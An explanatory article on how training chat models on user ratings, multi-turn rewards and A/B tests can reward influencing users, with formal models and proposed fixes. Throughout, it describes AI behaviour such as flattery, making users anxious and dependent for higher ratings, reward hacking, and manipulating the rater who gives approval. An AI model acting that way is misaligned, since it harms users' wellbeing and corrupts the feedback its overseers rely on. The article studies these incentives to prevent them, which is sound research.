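# How training on user ratings and conversations can reward AI models for influencing their users

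## How training on users' reactions can reward influencing them

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT partly on people's reactions to the models' replies. At first, these reactions came mostly from paid annotators following written instructions. Many developers now also use feedback from the public, such as thumbs-up clicks, emoji reactions, and whether someone keeps chatting or comes back the next day. A model can earn better feedback by giving people replies they like, or by changing people so that they rate later replies more generously than they would have before. Whether a training method rewards such influence depends on how many turns of a conversation count towards the score, what the developer does with new ratings, and how the developer picks the version to release.

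### How ratings become training

A developer starts by training a model on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. So the developer next trains the model on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning.

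OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training loop in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward, and the rule the model uses to choose its replies is called its policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the reward, whatever the reward measures.

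Nobody can read and score every reply that this loop produces, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a reply. In the classic recipe an annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a number, r(x, y), and training fits these numbers to the annotators' recorded choices. The assumed link is that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B with probability

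σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When the reward model gives two replies equal scores, it predicts that annotators will choose each one half the time. If one reply scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that annotators will choose it about 73% of the time. Once these predictions fit the annotators' choices well enough, the reward model replaces the annotators in training. But it predicts approval, which is only loosely related to quality. If annotators tend to pick long or flattering answers, the reward model will give those answers higher scores.

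### Annotators and users

Annotators are expensive, while users' reactions are free to the developer. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for comparisons, delivered over about six weeks, costs roughly $500,000. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, write that interest in user feedback is also growing because satisfied users are good for business and because the feedback allows a model to adapt to each person. Users' reactions may also be a more valid measure of a good reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, point out that annotators' guidelines reflect what researchers think a good reply is, and that the people who use the product may care about other things.

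However, the data are much sparser. At Meta, users put a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. A heart also rates a single reply rather than comparing two, so Han and colleagues trained their reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive one. The hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked instead for feedback in users' follow-up messages and found that training on it improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

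The most important factor for influence is who rates the replies. An annotator usually judges a conversation from outside, and the model has little information about them. A user rates a reply addressed to them, after telling the model about their job, their marriage or their politics, so the model can tailor its reply to them. Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers as an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of truth or the user's interests, but it is awkward in practice because a conversation has to continue in real time.

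Annotators can be influenced too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that when a third party supplies the feedback, the incentive is to influence that third party, and that flattery, an air of authority or a well-placed omission may all work. But a reply can affect far more later ratings when the user gives them, because the user stays for the next turn and may come back every day for a year, while an annotator scores the reply and moves on to someone else's conversation.

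### Catering and shaping

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about taxes in words that reveal their politics. The chatbot agrees with them, and they tap the thumbs-up. This is called catering, because the model gave the user something they already rated highly, whether or not it was good for them. Williams and colleagues built one of their test settings around this kind of exchange.

Shaping means changing a user's beliefs, feelings or preferences so that later ratings differ. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her, and she settles into a bad diet without guilt. She is really satisfied in the end,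 but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

A rough way to tell the two cases apart is to ask how the person, as they were at the start, would have rated the later replies. The taxpayer would have rated them just as highly, but Alice would have marked down an assistant that helped her order fast food. The ratings alone don't distinguish the cases, since thumbs-up can rise either because the replies changed to suit the users or because the users came to like the replies. The two cases can also blend over time, because months of agreement may harden a mild opinion. Influencing users is not always bad, either. A good tutor changes what a pupil believes, and the pupil may well rate later lessons higher as a result.

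### Later turns of the same conversation

Any reply can affect its own rating. It can also affect later ratings, most directly through the rest of the conversation, since the user's next message and next rating come after the model's last reply. Whether training gives the model credit for those later ratings depends on the horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards count when evaluating an action.

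Suppose a conversation has two turns, and the chatbot's first reply can either be honest or make the user anxious and dependent on the chatbot. The user likes the manipulative reply slightly less than the honest one when they read it. But by the next turn they need reassurance, and they rate the chatbot very highly for providing it.

| First reply | Rating of first reply | Rating of next turn | Sum |
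|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Makes the user anxious and dependent | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Training that scores each turn separately favors the honest reply, 0.4 to 0.3, but training on the sum of both turns favors the manipulative reply, 1.2 to 1.0. The manipulative reply gives up 0.1 on the first turn to gain 0.3 on the second, so it still scores higher overall if training multiplies the second turn's reward by any discount factor above one third. When these two replies are the only options, the summed objective creates an influence incentive, meaning that every policy that scores best on it changes the user, compared with a system that does nothing.

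Using a short horizon does not always stop training from rewarding harmful influence. In a different invented example, the bad reply is flattery, which the user rates 0.5 but soon sees through, rating the next turn 0.4. An honest reply gets 0.4 and then 0.6. An objective that scores each turn separately favours flattery, 0.5 against 0.4, while one that sums both turns favours honesty, 1.0 against 0.9.

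Standard training of chat models has mostly scored only the next reply. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues wrote that one could imagine summing users' thumbs-up ratings over a whole conversation, but that this was not known to be common practice. Researchers have since moved closer to it. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play the user's part and rate the assistant at every turn. They used those ratings as rewards for reinforcement learning over several turns, and matched the results of a separate judge model with less than half the computation. They aimed to improve the assistant, but when ratings from several turns count together, a reply can be rewarded for how it changes the (simulated) user between turns.

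Even if a training objective rewards influencing users, the trained model may not have acquired that as a goal. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. It is pursued only if the learner behaves that way. A model may never try a manipulative reply during training, or it may learn an easier way to earn reward instead. A model that does unsettle its users may only have learned a worried tone that happened to score well.

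### Later rounds of training

Developers release a model, collect ratings from its users, train the next version on those ratings, and release that version. If the first version changed its users' preferences, developers train the second on ratings that reflect the change.

When each round uses only immediate ratings, this cycle creates no incentive to change users, because no reply gets credit for ratings that arrive after the next release. Users can still change. If a chatbot is slightly too agreeable, its users may get used to agreement over some months and begin to mark down replies that contradict them. The next version, trained on their ratings, then agrees more, and the pattern repeats, although nobody optimised a policy to produce that habit. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not necessarily prevent it, since it may still occur incidentally.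 They also note that an audience can change without any individual changing, because people who dislike the product leave and the average rating among those who remain goes up.

Training can still reward a model that chooses one reply at a time for influencing users if the rating covers a long stretch of time. Suppose the developer scores each reply by whether the user returned the next day, or by the total rating of the conversation that followed. Each reply's score then includes its later effects. In the two-turn example above, a system that chooses the first reply with the highest predicted total rating for the conversation picks the manipulative one, because its total is 1.2 and the alternative's is 1.0.

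Retraining then extends this. Carroll and colleagues analyze a recommender system that always shows the item with the best forecast of some long-term measure, such as the viewing time for a whole session, which YouTube was using in 2016. The first forecast assumes that whatever follows the current item will go as it did under the old system. Retraining on the new system's logs corrects that assumption, so the next forecast is better and the choices improve again. Carroll and colleagues prove that, with accurate enough forecasts, this cycle converges on the policy that full long-horizon reinforcement learning would find, although no step looks like long-term planning. Real systems don't meet the proof's conditions because forecasts are poor, audiences change for other reasons, and companies filter and reorder what the model selects.

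### The choice between versions

Before a full release, a company usually runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of the product and compares the results. OpenAI says the measures it looks at include thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta's researchers ran seven-day tests of each of the eight publicly released versions of a social chatbot and compared how much people used them.

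Such a test can favour versions that influence users, even if the developer trained every candidate only on immediate ratings. A version that makes people dependent on it on Monday gets credit when they return on Thursday. In effect, the selection has a horizon as long as the test, and if the company chooses by return visits, it rewards whatever brings people back. Effects that outlast the test count for much less, because the next test splits the affected users at random between the old version and the new one.

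Krueger and colleagues found a small-scale analogue in toy tasks where a learner could make its own future easier by changing its surroundings. The learners responded only to immediate reward, and under ordinary training they did not use this opportunity. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now used the opportunity, even though the reward was unchanged. The experiment shows that selection can bring out influence, but it is weak evidence of how strongly A/B tests do so, because a company that compares two or three chatbots selects far less intensively.

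The gains from repeated tests do add up, though. *SAGE* (2026) reports eight cycles of A/B tests that selected instructions for a mental-health chatbot by how many users came back the next day. Multiplying the winning instructions' gains together gives a 29.4% rise in that rate, but instructions win partly by luck, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 13.2%. The rise could have come from the chatbot becoming more helpful or from people finding it harder to leave.

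## Formal models in which the system can change what people want

The invented chatbot that makes its user anxious earns a higher total because its first reply changes how the user rates the second. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning has no place for that change. It describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts: a set S of states (for a chatbot, the conversation so far), a set A of actions (the replies it could give), a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives that step a number. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps:

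R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

The function R stays the same throughout, so using it to represent what a person wants means assuming that their wants don't change.

Carroll and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has the form (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ). S and A mean what they did before, and the rest is new or altered:

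- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person could come to be in. One cognitive state, θ, covers everything in the person that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and leaves the person in θ′. An action can therefore change the person as well as the situation.
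- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the number that a person in cognitive state θ would give that step. There is one such function for every θ in Θ.

A single step can thus have several scores, some from cognitive states the person isn't in at the time. People often make judgments like this, as when someone sober hands over their car keys because of what they may want to do after four drinks.

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as part of the state and keeping a single reward function either assumes, without argument, that each step should be judged by the person's standards at that moment, or leaves open whose standards count. Once a developer has decided whose standards count, they can always rewrite the DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP by recording the whole history in the state, but the rewriting doesn't help them decide.

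### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob starts in his natural state, and a system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions as follows.

| Action | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
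| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

By Bob's original standards, three steps of doing nothing are worth 30 and three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300. By the conspiracy theorist's standards, doing nothing is worth −300 and conspiracy theories are worth 300. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, as is the case here. The developer has to choose whose standards to use before training the system, and that choice determines how the system will treat Bob.

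One natural choice is to judge each step by the standards the person has when it happens. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and write it as

U_RT = the sum over t of R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step t. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because natural Bob judges it. Each later one earns 100, because the conspiracy theorist judges it. Over H steps the system collects 100H − 200 by showing conspiracy theories every time and 10H by doing nothing.

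| Horizon H | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From a horizon of three steps onwards, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

A defender of real-time reward could object that the result depends on the scores chosen for the example. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, his first score should be far below −100, low enough to outweigh all the pleasure that follows. Carroll and colleagues point out that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on adjusting their scores to outweigh each other forever. They add that summing the scores assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. That dispute is about Bob's welfare and doesn't affect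 the incentive, because a developer who adds up thumbs-up clicks counts a converted user's click the same as anyone else's.

In another example from the same paper, the person unambiguously prefers the system to do nothing, by five points both before and after being influenced. At first they give 5 to doing nothing and 0 to an influencing action. Once influenced, they give 25 and 20. Over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 25. The system gains by making the person a more generous rater. This gain depends on scores given to single replies, such as hearts and thumbs-up. If the person instead picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, the extra 20 points apply to both replies and cancel out.

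### Whose standards training uses

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come close to optimising real-time reward. Each click or minute of viewing depends on the user's preferences at that moment, which earlier recommendations may have changed, and the system is trained to maximise the total. A chatbot trained to maximise the sum of a user's thumbs-up ratings over a conversation would have nearly the same objective.

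Training on people's retrospective judgments is more like what Carroll and colleagues call final reward:

U_final = the sum over t of R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Here the person judges every step from their final cognitive state, θ_H. There is a reasonable case for this, since people often know better in hindsight. An annotator who reads a whole reply and then compares it with another judges in roughly this way, as does a user who gives one thumbs-up at the end of a long chat.

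In Bob's case, final reward favours manipulation even over a single step. If the system does nothing, Bob ends the step unchanged and gives it 10. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100. His original score of −100 is not counted, because final reward uses only the preferences he has at the end. Real-time reward does count the −100 for the first step, so influence takes three steps to score higher than doing nothing. Under final reward, a chatbot's reply only has to persuade the reader that it is good by the time they finish reading it.

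These objectives match real training only loosely. To fit standard training on human feedback to the final reward objective, Carroll and colleagues treat every token (a word or piece of a word) as a step and suppose that the annotator's opinion shifts as they read, then resets before the next reply. They admit that this stretches the idea of a changing preference. If the whole reply counts as one step, the same training looks like an objective with a horizon of one. They also assume that the conversation reveals the person's cognitive state and that everyone changes in the same way. If those assumptions fail, the reward model learns a mix of standards from different people at different moments. Carroll and colleagues expect this mix to reward influence too, but the kind of influence would be harder to predict.

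*MONA* (2025) supports the point about single steps with a different training method, which rewards a model only for its next action and relies on an overseer's approval to account for the longer term. The paper proves that this method removes the model's incentive to prepare future reward hacks, which raise the measured reward without doing what the developer wanted. But the model still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

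### When changing someone pays off

To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, π_noop, which always takes a do-nothing action. Under inaction the person passes through some sequence of cognitive states, ξ^θ = (θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}), with some probability. The distribution over these sequences, P(ξ^θ | π_noop), is the person's natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if

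P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

and an influence incentive exists, as before, when this holds for every optimal policy. If even one of the best policies leaves the person's natural evolution alone, there is no incentive in this sense, although a trained system might still end up with one of the others.

Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward must create such an incentive. It covers DR-MDPs with finitely many states and actions and exactly two cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new. The person starts in θ_old. Nothing happens by chance, only a particular influencing action in a particular state can move the person to θ_new, and nothing can move them back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s and cognitive state θ:

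r̄(π, s, θ) = the limit, as h → ∞, of (1/h) × U_RT over the first h steps.

Let s* be the state just after the change, and let Π_old be the set of policies that never change the person. The theorem states that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s*, θ_new) − max over π′ in Π_old of r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

for a positive number ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever H is large enough. Put simply, if the changed person can be made to give better ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever would, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes them.

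The proof works because the reward the system loses by changing someone is limited, while the gain keeps growing. The system takes a fixed number of steps to bring the person to the influencing action and loses a fixed amount of reward on the way. After that, it gains more than ε per step on average, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss, however large the loss and however small ε.

Influencing a user may take a long time to raise the system's total rating. Suppose that a reply lowers its own rating by half a point and raises every later rating by a hundredth of a point. It raises the total only if more than 50 later ratings count. Most conversations contain fewer ratings than that, but a daily user gives that many in a year. Discounting later ratings can also remove the advantage. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the later gains total at most 0.09 points, so the reply lowers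 the discounted total however long the conversation is.

The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system stops showing him conspiracy theories. If his conversion were permanent, the total reward for showing them at every step would be the same, so influence would still produce a higher total from the third step. Real people have far more than two cognitive states, drift partway back, and react unpredictably. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so an incentive may still exist in these messier cases, but finding out would require a new analysis.

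The argument's most important premise is that the system can bring people into a state in which they give higher ratings in the long run than it could get from them as they are. Whether this is true of chatbot users is a factual question that can't be established by mathematics alone. Being fond of a chatbot would probably be one such state, and so might having learned enough algebra to enjoy the harder lessons.

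### Longer and shorter horizons

Before Carroll and colleagues' paper, researchers disagreed about horizons. Some recommended short ones to prevent influence, others gave examples of influence at a horizon of one, and another argued that a longer horizon could remove some influence. Carroll and colleagues explain how all of them could be right. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system can't learn a ten-step plan if its training only covers five steps. It also gives influence more time to make up for any ratings it loses at first. But it can also reveal the damage that influence does later, if that damage lowers the ratings.

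All three effects appear in an example from the paper's appendix. A system commits at the start either to doing nothing, which earns 1 point per step, or to influencing the person at every step. The person dislikes the first two influencing actions and gives each −10. Those two actions change the person, who then gives the third 9, the fourth 8, the fifth 7 and so on, as the appeal wears off.

| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing | Better choice |
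|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 (too short to change the person) | Do nothing |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Do nothing |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Do nothing |

A developer who sees influence at a horizon of 10 could remove it by shortening the horizon to 5 or lengthening it to 16, but couldn't tell that either would work without knowing how the person changes. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, though they don't expect to see such a case in practice.

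A system with the shortest planning horizon can still influence users in harmful ways. Clickbait is one example, and flattery that a user soon sees through is similar. Clickbait gets a higher immediate reward than ordinary news, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers the rewards they give from then on. A system that looks only one step ahead recommends clickbait to every user who still trusts it. A system that plans further ahead recommends ordinary news, except on the last step of a fixed plan, when there are no later rewards to lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

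Lengthening a recommender system's horizon to eliminate clickbait can create another problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical system in which the longer horizon gives it time to build addictive habits in users, which increase its reward only later. They leave open whether real recommender systems find such strategies.

For chatbots, the closest thing to clickbait is a reply that feels good now and helps less later. *Position* (2026) argues for optimising language models for users' well-being. It objects that current training uses preferences between replies in a single session, which reward agreement, validation and a smooth conversation, even when the person fares worse afterwards. Training over a longer horizon would help only if the later harm lowered a later rating. Alice, the user whose assistant's reassurance led her into a bad diet, was satisfied at the end, so no horizon,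 however long, would have lowered her assistant's ratings.

What users are recommended can also depend on how far ahead they look. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to start watching or chatting, but stop on impulse. Suppose that a tempting item holds someone for 30 minutes and a more worthwhile one for 10. An algorithm that maximises time spent will recommend the tempting item unless the person turns it down more than two-thirds of the time, and with each refusal they give up whatever they would have got out of it. Only people who give enough weight to future recommendations find this worthwhile, so the others keep getting the tempting item. Shirali finds that a way to signal dislike with a little effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces the foresight they need.

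The people in this model keep the same interests throughout a session, and the algorithm does well by catering to their impulses. So even without changing what people want, a system can hold them longer than they would choose.

### What doing nothing means for a chatbot

The definition of influence depends on the inaction policy, and it isn't obvious what that policy is for a chatbot. A chatbot that never replies would annoy people, and one that refuses every request would send them elsewhere, perhaps to another chatbot. The developer could instead compare the chatbot with its previous version, a search engine or no product at all, but each comparison gives a different answer. If a companion chatbot makes a lonely user slightly less inclined to call friends, it has influenced the user relative to having no chatbot, but perhaps not relative to last year's version.

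Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Social media researchers have compared feeds against reverse chronological order, random recommendations, other recommender systems and no platform at all, but have not agreed on which is neutral. Carroll and colleagues conclude that more caution about influence is needed where inaction is especially hard to define, which is sensible but doesn't provide a way to measure the influence.

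What people want may also change without any influence from the system. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people's moral preferences shifted from one session to the next, and raises the question of which session's preferences an AI system should follow. The DR-MDP definition allows for such drift because it compares two distributions of change. But anyone measuring influence by questioning users before and after they use a chatbot would need a comparison group to avoid attributing to the chatbot changes that would have happened anyway.

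A chatbot can influence a comparison group of people who don't use it if they talk to people who do. Asking what would happen if one person stopped using the chatbot is therefore different from asking what would happen if it didn't exist. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could represent a whole society's changing values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies the problem at that level, examining how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people and the network that connects them.

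In a direct response to the DR-MDP paper, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is natural and expected, and that nobody should try to eliminate it. They replace inaction with a baseline policy π₀ that suits the setting. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor. They then limit how far the system may move the person away from where the baseline would have taken them:

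d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ δ_max at every step t, and the sum of these distances over all steps ≤ B.

Here d measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the two policies, δ_max limits that distance at any one step, and B limits the total over the whole period. If an AI tutor changes its pupils about as much as a good teacher would, it adds little to that total.

Kanwal and Tran leave the distance, the limits and the baseline for others to choose, so their rule is still an outline. Because it compares averages, it also misses some cases that the original definition catches. A system that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could score a distance of zero, even though the distributions that Carroll and colleagues compare would differ.

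### Teaching, persuasion and manipulation

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against inaction, so a good teacher influences every pupil, and a system that changes people by accident influences them too. They mention an objective that rewards only random behaviour. If that behaviour happens to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive by their definition, even though the changes don't raise the reward. Earlier definitions counted only cases in which a system could score higher by controlling the person's reward function. Carroll and colleagues chose a broader definition because side effects can also do harm. Their definition is useful for finding where a training objective will change people, but it doesn't help decide whether anyone should object.

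They show that no formula of this kind could decide it. In another of their examples, Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudge and scores it −100. Once she has energy, she wants to be nudged even when she is tired, and scores it 100. Her scores and the rules by which she changes are identical to Bob's. Many people would side with the energetic Diana and with the original Bob, but any objective that depends only on the scores must treat the two cases alike.

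The numbers don't show why the person changed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticizes preference-based models in general for recording what someone chooses but not their reasons, and so tending to treat every change of preference as equally valid. One alternative is to look at how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, in which the aims are open and the person is free to think things over. A chatbot that feeds a user's fear of being alone would count as manipulative, unlike a tutor who explains a proof.

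The test is harder to apply to a trained model, because "deliberately" is an awkward word for a system that may only have learned which tone earned good ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Kanwal and Tran try to formalize part of the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable influence by modeling what a person believes separately from what they want. They require that the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences never increase from one step to the next. A chatbot could then change what a user wants to eat by correcting a mistaken idea about a diet, but not by misleading them. As written, the rule would also forbid a lesson that briefly confuses a pupil before clearing things up. It wouldn't prevent a system from winning a user over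 with company and flattery, as long as it told them nothing false.

Carroll and colleagues use θ to represent both beliefs and wants, and they defend this on practical grounds. They accept that a change of belief usually shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function. But current methods for learning rewards can't separate beliefs from wants, because a thumbs-up reflects a user's mood, knowledge and values together.

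Carroll and colleagues concede that a DR-MDP's reward functions score actions and situations, but not changes from one cognitive state to another. Bob might not mind seeing the occasional conspiracy theory but hate the idea of being turned into someone who believes them. He can express that only by giving a low score to the action that would convert him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score such changes directly might capture more of what makes influence legitimate.

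## Objectives meant to remove the incentive, and what each gives up

A developer can rewrite the training objective so that it no longer rewards the model for changing its users, without asking people to score every way they might change. To do that, the developer first has to find which part of the reward comes from the change.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for it with causal influence diagrams. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, utility nodes stand for what training rewards, and structure nodes stand for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing affects another. For a chatbot whose reply can affect a later rating, two routes lead from the decision to the reward:

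- reply → rest of the conversation → later rating
- reply → user's state → later rating

A chatbot that fixes a bug in someone's code gets a better rating on the next turn by the first route, because the code now works, whereas the chatbot that made its user anxious got its extra points by the second.

A system has an instrumental control incentive over a node if it could change its expected reward by using its decision to alter that node alone. Formally, for some decision d and every optimal policy π*,

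E_π*[U_{X_d}] ≠ E_π*[U],

where U is the total reward, X is the node, and U_{X_d} is the reward if X took the value that d would give it while everything else went on as before. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the node to a reward. The user's state lies on such a chain, so the incentive is possible.

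A developer can run this check without knowing any of the numbers, but has to know where the diagram's arrows go. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is.

A developer can remove the incentive by making the system's reward independent of changes in the user's opinions. For a recommender system, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing real clicks with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The system is still rewarded for showing people what they like, so it can cater to them, but it gets no reward for changing their opinions. Ordinary logs already contain the effects of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict whether a user would click each post if they saw it on its own. For a chatbot, that would mean collecting ratings from people who haven't already spent weeks talking to it.

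### Scoring a reply as if the user had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, and give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. If the user's state is the delicate part, scoring a candidate reply takes four steps:

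1. Choose a default reply.
2. Estimate how the user's state would develop after the default reply.
3. Work out how the rest of the conversation would go after the candidate reply, with the user's state held at that estimate.
4. Add up the ratings along this imagined course and train on the total.

In the example of the anxious user, the honest reply earned 0.4 and then 0.6, and the manipulative one earned 0.3 and then 0.9. If the honest reply is the default and a calm user would give the reassuring second turn 0.6, the manipulative reply's total falls from 1.2 to 0.9, below the honest reply's 1.0, because the extra 0.3 that came from the user's anxiety no longer counts.

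In the paper's example, a system has to fetch an ice cream. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. The long route earns only 1 because the ice cream melts. A system with the ordinary objective pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. Under the path-specific objective, the system scores the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route. A chatbot trained like this would have no reason to make a user dependent, but if the user became dependent anyway, it would serve that dependence.

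The second step, estimating the user's undisturbed state, is the hard one. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to do it: simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, apply a rule for how such states usually drift, or assume that the user stays the same. Developers can't determine by experiment which estimate is right beyond a single time step. They can give some users the candidate reply and others the default, but they can't let a reply change the conversation while keeping the user's mind as the default would have left it. The scores therefore depend on a simulator or on assumptions that developers can't fully check against data. A bad estimate makes the scores inaccurate but doesn't bring back the control incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the reply.

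Users may still change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only when the state is stable. They tried it in a simulation in which people grow more interested in the topics they see. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in people's preferences with almost no loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, some of which occurred even with random recommendations.

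Such side effects don't amount to a control incentive, but if every optimal policy has them, there is still an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition. A system can also have a control incentive without an influence incentive. For example, a recommender system with a long horizon avoids clickbait because losing users' trust would reduce later clicks. It has a control incentive over trust, but its best policy leaves trust unchanged. The narrower definition is more useful for redesigning an objective, and the broader one for predicting whether users will change.

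### Choosing whose standards count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for DR-MDPs, including the real-time and final rewards that turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Initial reward judges every step by the standards the person had at the start:

U_initial = the sum over t of R_{θ₀}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The reasoning is that a system can't gain by changing what someone wants if their later wants never count. This objective works for Bob if he starts in his natural state. If the developer first learns his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps him one, and makes him one again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot for Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer learns his preferences. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he was bound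 to question them later. Learning his preferences again every few months might not help, because by then he may ask for more of that encouragement.

Lock-in can also mean keeping people away from experiences that might change what they want. In another example, a robot and a person play a cooking game. The person starts out caring only about delivering plates, but comes to enjoy whichever task they do. A robot that maximizes initial reward has reason to stop the person from ever handling an onion, even when handling one would raise the team's score, because they might start to like it.

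Initial reward can also push people away from their starting preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues poetry on his own, but an AI assistant can motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and gives each further step −10. Initial reward ignores those scores and uses only his original preferences, so the best policy makes him a poet and keeps him one. The system is rewarded for his being a poet, and his change of heart and unhappiness are side effects. If he disliked the life more, his real-time reward would be even lower, but the best policy would be the same.

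Carroll and colleagues consider this a bad result but accept that readers may disagree with their verdicts. Someone who values achievement above contentment might agree with the ambitious Derek. But the system has changed him either way, which initial reward was supposed to prevent.

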